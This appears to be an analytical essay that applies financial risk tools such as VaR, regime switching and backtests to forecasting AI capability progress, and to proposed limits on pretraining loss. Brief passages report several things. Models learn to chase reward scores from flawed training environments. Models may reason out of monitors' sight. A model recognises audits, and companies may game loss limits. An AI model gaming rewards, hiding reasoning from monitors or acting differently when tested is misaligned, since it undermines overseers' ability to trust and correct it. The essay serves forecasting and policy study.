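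$$\frac{p\,f_{\text{fast}}(x)}{p\,f_{\text{fast}}(x) + (1-p)\,f_{\text{slow}}(x)}$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the gain in each regime. Starting from even odds in April 2023, Epoch AI's gains produce these results.

| End of quarter | Gain | Probability of the fast regime |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 0.3 | 2% |
| June 2024 | 3.5 | 10% |
| September 2024 | 6.6 | 63% |
| December 2024 | 6.0 | 92% |
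| June 2026 | 3.9 | 94% |

The planner can then calculate the VaR from a mixture of the two regimes. At the end of September 2024, the 95% VaR for the next quarter would have been 6.7 points, already close to the fast regime's 7.2.

Financial markets alternate between calm and turbulent regimes, so a long record contains many switches that can be used to estimate the probabilities of switching. The capability record contains one or two switches, and it gives no reason to expect a return to the slow regime. A model with two regimes also cannot represent a third, faster one.

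### How far to trust an alarm

Ho and colleagues tested how soon a break would show up in benchmark scores. They simulated models that suddenly start to improve twice as fast while benchmarks keep getting harder at a steady rate. They estimated capability from the simulated scores, then fitted two line segments to the frontier without fixing the date of the break in advance. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the new slope to the old exceeded a threshold.

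With moderate noise, a doubling of pace was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

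This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. On average, the method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in pace, and that the method would detect a real doubling 90% of the time (an assumed figure). After an alarm, the probability is

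$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.38} \approx 21\%$$

| False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, the probability of a break after an alarm is below 50%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, as long as the 90% detection rate is right. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability of a break from 21% to 38%, but the ECI and time horizon measure many of the same models, so both can be wrong at the same time.

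Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations to investigate further. They call it ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics that includes the CUSUM. How many false alarms a planner should accept depends on how disruptive the response would be. One false alarm in three may be acceptable if an alarm only leads a team to run extra tests, but that rate would be far too high for a rule that halts a training run.

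### The break of 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues' method placed a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their capability units a year, or from about 8.4 to 16.4 points on the ECI scale. That is a factor of 1.95, just below their alarm threshold of 2. Estimates of a true doubling fall on both sides of 2, so a threshold of exactly 2 can miss one.

April was five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. One reason for the early date may be that Epoch AI's scores had already risen with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. Another may be that the method fits a connected line, which can accommodate the jump of September 2024 only by bending before it. Epoch AI later estimated a 90% acceleration in the ECI, again in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in time horizon in October. METR's original paper on time horizons had suggested a larger change, with the doubling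 time falling from seven months to four.

The curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's tasks doesn't remove this break, because it barely changes the estimates of ability. Lewis suspects that newer benchmarks exaggerate recent progress, which could still explain part of the break.

In its April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI asked which shape of curve would have forecast progress best. Its eight candidates were:

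- a single straight line;
- separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning;
- a line with a break only where the BIC justified one;
- five curves that steepen steadily, from one that accelerates only logarithmically to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

It fitted them to the ECI, the logarithm of time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits.

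The test imitated a forecaster working at the time. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models, then added one observation, refitted and repeated. It ran the test on data prepared in four ways, one of which interpolated daily values between records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping any single observation changed which curve performed best.

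Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the two separate lines predicted best across them. Several steepening curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the test supports a faster pace since 2024 more strongly than any particular shape. The two lines also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning mattered, which no forecaster knew in mid-2024. "Reasoning" stands for several changes that came within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

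WeirdML was the only benchmark on which a single straight line predicted best. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that one curve fits its data very well from June 2023 to February 2026, although it uses a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take people. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

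The three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, so the 2024 break may have been a change of regime only in those areas. A planner concerned with persuasion or laboratory biology can't assume that the rate of progress doubled there too.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

A second acceleration appeared on Anthropic's own version of the ECI (AECI). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold estimate. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Overall, METR judged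 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The internal models count against that reading, and including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay notes that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, probably because they are versions of the same base model. At the new pace of 29 points a year, 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress. The internal data therefore contain fewer independent observations than the chart appears to show. dprkay favours a jump combined with a steeper slope, which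 would need a smaller acceleration than 1.9.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI speeding up Anthropic's research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. It had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it would take to double the rate of capability progress, which depends on computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally,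 and experiments don't speed up, effective labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is about 10 times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave estimates of up to 12-fold, but METR put little weight on the polls because respondents had not thought about their answers for long. A tenfold increase is far above the factor of 1.6 that Todd cited for spring 2026. Either AI's contribution grew greatly in half a year, the two figures measure different things, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR believes. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

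The best rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist (2024) made this argument after METR's assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. Each company's pace of improvement doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The 2024 break in the overall frontier came from OpenAI's models, and nobody attributed it to coding agents, which were too weak then. If a second cause had doubled the pace again, some company should by now be improving four times as fast as at the start.

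Epoch AI's scores can provide a rough check.

| Company | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 4 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 25 |

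These paces depend heavily on the models at each end. Claude 2's interval runs from 106 to 126, and Epoch AI changed its scoring method before the last score. Still, the table shows what nostalgebraist describes: the pace doubled at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only later. The table also fits a finding mentioned in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may be a return to the frontier after slower growth, which METR lists as a possible source of overestimation.

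The weak point of this explanation is timing. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The explanation therefore works only if reinforcement learning at Anthropic did not reach a large scale until later that year. METR saw internal figures on this, but outsiders can't check them. Both causes could also have contributed, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI assistance sustaining it, which is close to METR's own account of late 2025.

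### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss record has the sharpest break of the three series. In Cotra and Denain's two-segment fit, the yearly fall in loss grows about sevenfold in February 2026, from 0.022 to 0.156. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on the fit. The acceleration is better established than its sevenfold size, because the old slope is nearly flat and small changes in it move the ratio a lot. If the new slope stays at 0.156, raising the old one from 0.016 to 0.039 lowers the ratio from ten to four, while the difference between the two slopes falls only from 0.14 to 0.12.

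Some independent evidence supports the catch-up that gw proposes as the default explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one or two larger training runs using computing power that was already available.

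The size of the fall partly tests the catch-up explanation. Six months at the new slope lower the loss by 0.078, which would take three and a half years at the old slope. Two years of delayed progress and six months of current progress, both at the old slope, would account for 0.055, or about 70% of the fall. Catch-up could explain the rest if OpenAI's normal pace would have been faster than the average for 2022 to 2025, which is plausible because that average includes the years in which it failed to scale up.

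The loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic on 4 December allows a comparison with a company that hadn't stalled. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. A catch-up at OpenAI would explain this difference. But if Anthropic also sped up, both companies may share a cause, such as AI assistance with research, though they measure loss on different data.

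Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that burst is still to come, AI probably wasn't the main cause of the break in February 2026.

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) shows a break at that time. METR uses the MCI in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new slope in loss implies a much faster rise in the ECI than OpenAI's models have shown. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Neither is a reasoning model, so the pair gives a crude conversion of 370 points per unit of loss. At that rate, the old slope corresponds to 8 points a year, close to the pace before reasoning models, and the new slope corresponds to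 58. But OpenAI's best score rose by only about 14 points between GPT-5.2 Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 155.1 in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which held the record until November 2026.

On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models may also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they generate while working on a problem. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined effect. As an equation,

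$$\Delta C = -k\,\Delta L + \Delta U$$

where $C$ is the capability score, $L$ the loss, $k$ the conversion rate and $U$ the contribution from using output tokens well. The index can stay on trend in 2026 only if $\Delta U$ shrank at about the time that loss began to fall faster. That could happen if OpenAI moved effort from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but it would otherwise be a coincidence.

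METR describes the idea as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. Simpler explanations are that the conversion rate, which comes from only two models, may be much lower for stronger ones, or that lower loss on OpenAI's own code may help less with the tasks in the indices. A useful experiment would give models from before and after February 2026 the same number of output tokens. If METR is right, their scores should then follow the loss more closely.

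### Forecasting before the cause is known

The next forecast depends on which explanation is right. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should decline more slowly again. If Anthropic's acceleration came from reinforcement learning, its pace should settle at the new level. If AI is speeding up research, the pace may keep rising. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

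A planner can use a mixture while the evidence remains unclear. The example below, for Anthropic's best model, compares 3.9 points a quarter, roughly the pace before October 2025, with 7.25 points a quarter, or 29 a year. The standard deviation is again 2 points.

| Probability of the faster pace | 95% VaR for the next quarter |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 |
| 20% | 8.8 |
| 50% | 9.8 |
| 100% | 10.5 |

A 20% chance of the faster pace moves the VaR almost halfway from the slow forecast to the fast one. Planners who ignore that chance because the break is unproven risk a large error, since gains at the faster pace exceed 7.2 points in about half of all quarters.

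Forecasters could tell fairly quickly from new data which of these two paces is right. If both are equally likely at the start, one quarter with a gain of 7.25 points raises the probability of the faster pace to 80%, and a second such quarter raises it to 94%. A steadily rising pace would be harder to track, because the faster figure would already be too low by the time two quarters had confirmed it.

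## Strategic actors and feedback

New data on the pace of AI progress will come from companies that choose what to train for and what to release, and that may soon agree on limits. Risk desks have a similar problem, because share prices depend on traders, who react both to prices and to their own risk models.

### When risk limits cause the fall

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, define endogenous risk as the risk from shocks that a system generates or amplifies. It arises when people react to what happens and their reactions affect what happens next. Exogenous risk comes from shocks outside the system, such as a storm.

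Value-at-risk limits can create endogenous risk. When prices fall sharply, a bank's VaR may rise above its limit, and the bank has to sell. If many banks hold similar assets and use similar models, they sell at the same time, which lowers prices further and pushes more banks over their limits. Suppose that each fall of 1% leads to sales that lower the price by another $\varphi$ percent. An outside shock of size $s$ then causes a total fall of

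$$s(1 + \varphi + \varphi^2 + \dots) = \frac{s}{1-\varphi}, \qquad \varphi < 1$$

Here $\varphi$ corresponds to the branching ratio of a self-exciting process. If $\varphi$ is 0.8 when every large trader follows the rule, a 3% shock becomes a 15% fall. If only a tenth of them follow it, $\varphi$ is 0.08 and the fall is 3.3%. Danielsson and Shin therefore see little feedback when traders are small relative to the market or hold diverse positions.

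A risk model fitted to quiet years misses the effect because few traders are near their limits in those years. If daily returns in those years have a standard deviation of 1%, a normal distribution makes a 15% fall practically impossible. But once most traders are near their limits, a 3% shock is enough to cause such a fall, and shocks of that size occur about once every three years. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) simulates a market in which such limits are widespread. Prices were lower and more volatile than without the limits, and slumps were deeper and longer.

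The best-known example is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton, who developed the jump model. LTCM bought bonds that were slightly cheap because they were hard to sell, bet against very similar bonds that were easy to sell, and profited as the two prices converged. Its success attracted imitators, whose trades narrowed the price gaps and reduced everyone's profit. Because markets were calm, the funds borrowed more to keep their returns up.

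In July 1998, the bank Salomon Brothers closed its bond arbitrage desk, which held positions similar to LTCM's. As traders unwound these positions, prices moved against everyone who still held them. Lenders demanded more collateral, which forced further sales. In September, a group of banks had to rescue LTCM. Danielsson and Shin argue that with so much borrowing and imitation, some small shock was almost certain to start this spiral sooner or later, so the collapse was not extraordinary bad luck.

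Feedback can take over at a sharp threshold. London's Millennium Bridge swayed violently on its opening day in 2000 because pedestrians adjusted their steps to its movement, which pushed it further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then increased sharply with ten more, so measurements with 150 people would have given little warning.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

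Two other ideas from economics are easy to confuse with endogenous risk. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relationships in an economic model reflect decisions people make under the current policy. People decide differently under a new policy, so, he wrote, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". A model fitted under the old policy therefore can't be trusted to predict the effects of the new one.

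Goodhart's law, from the mid-1970s, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, was concerned with measures that governments try to control, such as the money supply.

| Idea | What changes | In finance | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous risk | The outcome, as people react to events and to one another | Banks near their limits sell together | A rival's release leads a company to bring its own forward |
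| Lucas critique | The relationships in a model, as a new policy changes decisions | Banks lend more riskily once the government promises to rescue them | Past gaps between releases stop predicting future ones after companies agree to slow down |
| Goodhart's law | The link between a measure and what it stood for | Banks pick assets whose measured risk is too low | Companies train for a benchmark without improving the wider skill |

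Endogenous risk can arise without a new policy or a target, and the Lucas critique applies even if nobody tries to influence a measure. A single rule can still cause all three effects. Danielsson (2024), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that how traders and authorities react stays hidden until a crisis, so there is little data for learning their reactions.

### Training for the test

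AI companies have an incentive to train for what benchmarks measure, since high scores attract customers and investors. Lewis calls benchmarks substantially endogenous to the models. Researchers design tests around what current models can almost do, and companies then train on similar tasks. Lewis suspects that a measurement artefact is behind the 2024 acceleration. This feedback could help explain such an artefact, and why WeirdML shows no clear break.

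The same problem occurs during training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score in practice environments, and Anthropic has thousands of them. A mistake in even one environment's rewards can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task properly, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post on pretraining loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence from Anthropic that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

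A model that trains for a programming test may become a better programmer, in which case its higher score is accurate. A planner can check by comparing the model's gains on well-known tests with its gains on new, unpublished tests of the same kind. If a model gains eight points on the public tests and five on the private ones, roughly three points of the public gain may not carry over to unfamiliar tests.

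The direction of the bias depends on the consequences of a high score. Companies want to look strong when a high score helps them sell a product, but may prefer to look weak when it triggers a restriction. A series of scores that overstated progress for years could therefore start to understate progress once a regulator adopts the series.

### Release decisions and smoothed data

Companies also decide which models the public sees. 机器之心 lists scores for three unreleased Anthropic models on the company's own version of the ECI.

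| Month in 2026 | Unreleased model | Released model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 |

The released models gained 4.8 points over this period and the unreleased ones gained 10.5. The gap between them in November equals about three months of progress at 29 points a year. OpenAI also had an unreleased model, with a pretraining loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That difference equals about two months of progress at the recent slope.

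Property investors know a related problem. Buildings rarely change hands, so funds rely on appraisers, who start from the previous valuation and adjust it only partly to new evidence. This makes property look less risky than it is. The standard correction assumes that the observed return $r^*_t$ is a weighted average of the true return $r_t$ and the last observed one:

$$r^*_t = w\,r_t + (1-w)\,r^*_{t-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_t = \frac{r^*_t - (1-w)\,r^*_{t-1}}{w}$$

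Suppose $w$ is 0.4 and the last appraised return before the example begins was 2%.

| Quarter | True return | Appraised return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | −10% | −2.8% |
| 3 | 2% | −0.9% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.3% |

In the appraisals, a sudden 10% fall appears as a mild fall followed by two weak quarters. The correction recovers the true figure for the second quarter: $(-2.8 - 0.6 \times 2)/0.4 = -10$. If true returns are independent, the standard deviation of appraised returns is $\sqrt{w/(2-w)}$ times that of true returns, which is half in this example. The correlation between successive appraised returns is $1-w$, so analysts can estimate $w$ from it.

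The same equation describes a company that releases its progress gradually. If each release closes a fixed share $w$ of the gap between the last public model and the best internal one, public gains are a weighted average of the latest internal gain and the previous public gain. An analyst could then infer internal scores from public ones.

It isn't clear that companies behave this way. Opus 5.5 closed 39% of the distance from Fable 5.1 to September's internal model, but we can't tell from a few releases whether that share is fixed. The correlation between recent quarterly ECI gains is near zero, which gives no sign of smoothing, but it is based on only nine quarters.

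The correction can also make the data worse. Suppose a company improves by a steady 4 points a quarter but releases a model only every second quarter. Its public gains are 0, 8, 0 and 8, so holding models back makes steady progress look like a series of jumps. With $w$ at 0.4, the correction turns an 8 into 20 and the following 0 into −12.

Missing models are a more serious limitation. Appraisals eventually reflect a fall in the market, but a model that a company never releases or reports never appears in the public data, and no formula can recover it. Companies may be especially cautious with models that show a large and dangerous gain, so the missing observations may be the ones a tail estimate needs. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that checking a forecast could also take longer if companies don't quickly release their most powerful systems.

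Public scores are the right series for planners worried about misuse by ordinary customers, but not for those worried about theft of a company's best model or about AI that speeds up research inside the company.

### A limit on pretraining loss

When OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's loss was 0.732 in November. At the recent slope, it would enter that range in early February 2027 and fall below it by the end of March. At the slope before 2026, it would not reach the range until 2028.

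Loss is useful for this purpose because it covers many abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as quickly as benchmarks, and can serve as a warning of capabilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Loss per token needs adjusting before it can be compared between companies with different tokenisers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If one company's model splits a passage into 20 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 and another's splits it into 30 with an average loss of 0.6, both have a total loss of 18 and predict the passage equally well. This difference is easy to correct by comparing total loss, if both companies use the same text.

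Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one of which is that it misses reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their capability scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

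Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from downloadable reasoning models. Among models with equally good base models, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the frontier of downloadable models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could cut the pace of progress by at most half. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training.

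Kaplan's next objection is an example of Goodhart's law. A company could make its loss look worse, without weakening the finished model, by changing the last phase of pretraining, adding a second training objective or formatting its data differently from the test text. This would cost the company almost nothing because customers don't pay for low loss, whereas lowering its ECI score would require selling a worse product or lying about it.

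Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a simple example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing one. A milder version would be harder to spot. If a model gave one token in a hundred a probability of one in a million, its average loss would rise by about 0.13, enough to hide ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training data and code, and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company has suppressed. They add that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear, for example if a company adopts a new training objective for good reasons.

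Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, while Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on the same post, calls it "very Goodhartable". Both can be right. It is hard to make a model look better than it is on text it hasn't seen, so loss is a good measure for companies that want to show their progress. But companies under a limit gain by making their models look worse, so a limit requires a measure that makes this hard to do.

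The remaining objection is that a limit could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Companies might use smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Similarly, Danielsson (2003) argued that the Basel II banking rules, which tied the capital a bank must hold to its measured risk, could make individual banks and the whole system riskier.

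Kaplan's evidence comes from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But the comparison varies the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test whether heavier reinforcement learning is riskier. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, which may have lowered its score. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

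Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would still welcome the limit but are more concerned about what happens when it ends. Companies would keep finding better training methods that the limit barred them from using, and could apply them all at once if someone relaxed or broke the limit.

For a forecaster, such a limit resembles a fixed exchange rate. Suppose it slows progress from 14 ECI points a year to 7, and companies store the other 7 points as unused research. If quarterly progress has a standard deviation of 2 points, the quarterly 95% VaR during that year is 5.0 points. If companies then use all the stored research in one quarter and return to the old pace, the frontier gains 10.5 points. A planner who relied on the record of that calm year would be less prepared for the jump. Larsen and colleagues reply that the benefits of the delay may outweigh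 the harm from the later acceleration, and that companies could lift the limit gradually.

Training-compute thresholds show that a measure can fail even if nobody games it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that companies now get much of their progress from other methods. Companies had commercial reasons to adopt those methods anyway, so the shift isn't good evidence of Goodhart's law.

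Kaplan would combine loss with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose independently audited limits on the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The cap would need a definition of capabilities research that companies can't escape by renaming their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

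### Does strategy defeat the analogy?

Banks find risk models useful even though markets are full of strategic actors. Danielsson and Shin see little harm in treating risk as exogenous while markets function normally, but they consider performance in quiet times largely irrelevant because risk systems are meant for crises. This objection is strong if one failure can ruin the bank, but weaker for a planner whose safety buffer only has to be large enough in nineteen quarters out of twenty.

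The selling spiral also requires people to act on the risk estimate in ways that change the outcome. A planner's private forecast of the ECI's VaR doesn't affect what any company trains or releases. If a regulator turns the forecast into a limit, it can affect those decisions, and anyone who then uses past data has to consider the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law.

In one respect, AI capability is easier to forecast than share prices. If traders knew that a share would rise by 10% next month, they would buy it now and push the price up immediately. Competition removes most predictable gains this way, as when LTCM's imitators narrowed the price gaps it traded on. No trade can bring next year's AI capability forward to today, so a trend can continue after everyone has noticed it, and may even attract the investment that sustains it.

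A typical share might have an average quarterly return of 2% and a standard deviation of 10%, so the average is a fifth of the standard deviation. In the earlier ECI example, the average gain of 3.9 points is about twice the standard deviation. A forecaster who knows only the trend therefore knows much more about next quarter's AI capability than about next quarter's share price. However, the trend lasts only as long as its causes, as the change of pace in 2024 showed.

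The small number of leading AI companies makes forecasting harder. Danielsson argues that skilled people, computing power and data reinforce one another, so a handful of firms end up with most of all three. If $n$ equally important actors make independent decisions, the standard deviation of their average is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single actor. This is 1% for 10,000 traders but 58% for three AI companies, so one chief executive's decision can visibly change the record.

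Competition limits this effect, because the frontier depends on the best released model. Suppose three equally advanced companies each have a 30% chance of holding back their next model in a given quarter. If they decide independently, all three hold back in only 2.7% of quarters. If they follow a common limit, they may all hold back in 30% of quarters, then all release when the limit ends. A shared limit would therefore make the companies' decisions less diverse, and similar diversity normally keeps feedback weak in financial markets.

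With so few companies, though, a planner can find out about individual decisions and include them in a forecast. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. On a trend of 29 points a year, the delay could put its next gains about three points behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies and test unreleased models. If the evaluators publish their scores, forecasters will no longer have to infer internal progress from releases.

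## Backtests, overfitting and stress scenarios

Independent scores from inside AI companies would also give forecasters a way to check their risk estimates. Risk desks check theirs by backtesting. They compare past value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts with actual results and count the exceedances, the times the result went beyond the forecast. A 95% VaR for quarterly capability gains should have about one exceedance in twenty quarters. Two or three could be bad luck, so forecasters need a rule for when to stop trusting the model.

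### Kupiec's test

The economist Paul Kupiec published the standard rule in 1995. Let $p$ be the stated probability of an exceedance, $n$ the number of periods and $x$ the number of exceedances. The test compares how well $p$ explains the record with how well the observed rate, $x/n$, explains it:

$$LR = 2\left[x \ln\frac{x/n}{p} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-p}\right]$$

If the stated probability is right and the record is long, this statistic is above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For a 5% forecast over 20 quarters, the statistic is 2.8 after three exceedances and 5.6 after four, so the desk rejects the model only after four or more. With no exceedances it is 2.1, so even a model that is far too cautious would pass.

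| True exceedance rate | Chance of rejection within 20 quarters |
|---|---|
| 5% (the model is right) | 2% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 30% | 89% |

A model that understates the risk threefold still passes a backtest on five years of quarterly data about two times in three. Catching the error 82% of the time would take 60 quarters, or fifteen years. Banks can detect such errors much sooner because they test daily forecasts. If a bank's losses exceed its 1% daily VaR on 3% of days, one year of trading data reveals the error 62% of the time.

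Kupiec's test does not depend on the order of the exceedances. Four in a row are more alarming than four spread over five years, because they suggest the model does not reflect a change of regime. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the exceedance rate just after an exceedance with the rate at other times. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the exceedances cluster.

### Testing forward in time

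A backtest is fair only if the forecaster could have made each forecast at the time. Walk-forward testing ensures this by using only earlier data to forecast each period, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves.

Epoch AI's 13 quarterly gains show how much the method matters. A forecaster could set the 95% VaR at the mean of the known gains plus 1.645 standard deviations. Fitted to all 13 quarters at once, this rule gives a VaR of 6.55 points, and only the September 2024 gain of 6.6 points exceeds it. One exceedance in 13 looks about right for a threshold that should be exceeded 5% of the time.

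The walk-forward version, starting after four quarters, looks worse.

| Quarter ending | VaR from earlier quarters | Actual gain | Exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 0.3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| September 2024 | 3.3 | 6.6 | Yes |
| December 2024 | 6.3 | 6.0 | No |
| March 2025 | 7.3 | 2.0 | No |

The remaining five quarters have no exceedances, so the rule failed in two consecutive quarters out of nine. Yet neither test rejects it, because Kupiec's statistic (3.2) and Christoffersen's (3.3) are both below the critical value of 3.84. The first forecast was too low by a factor of more than ten, but the tests treat it the same as a slight exceedance.

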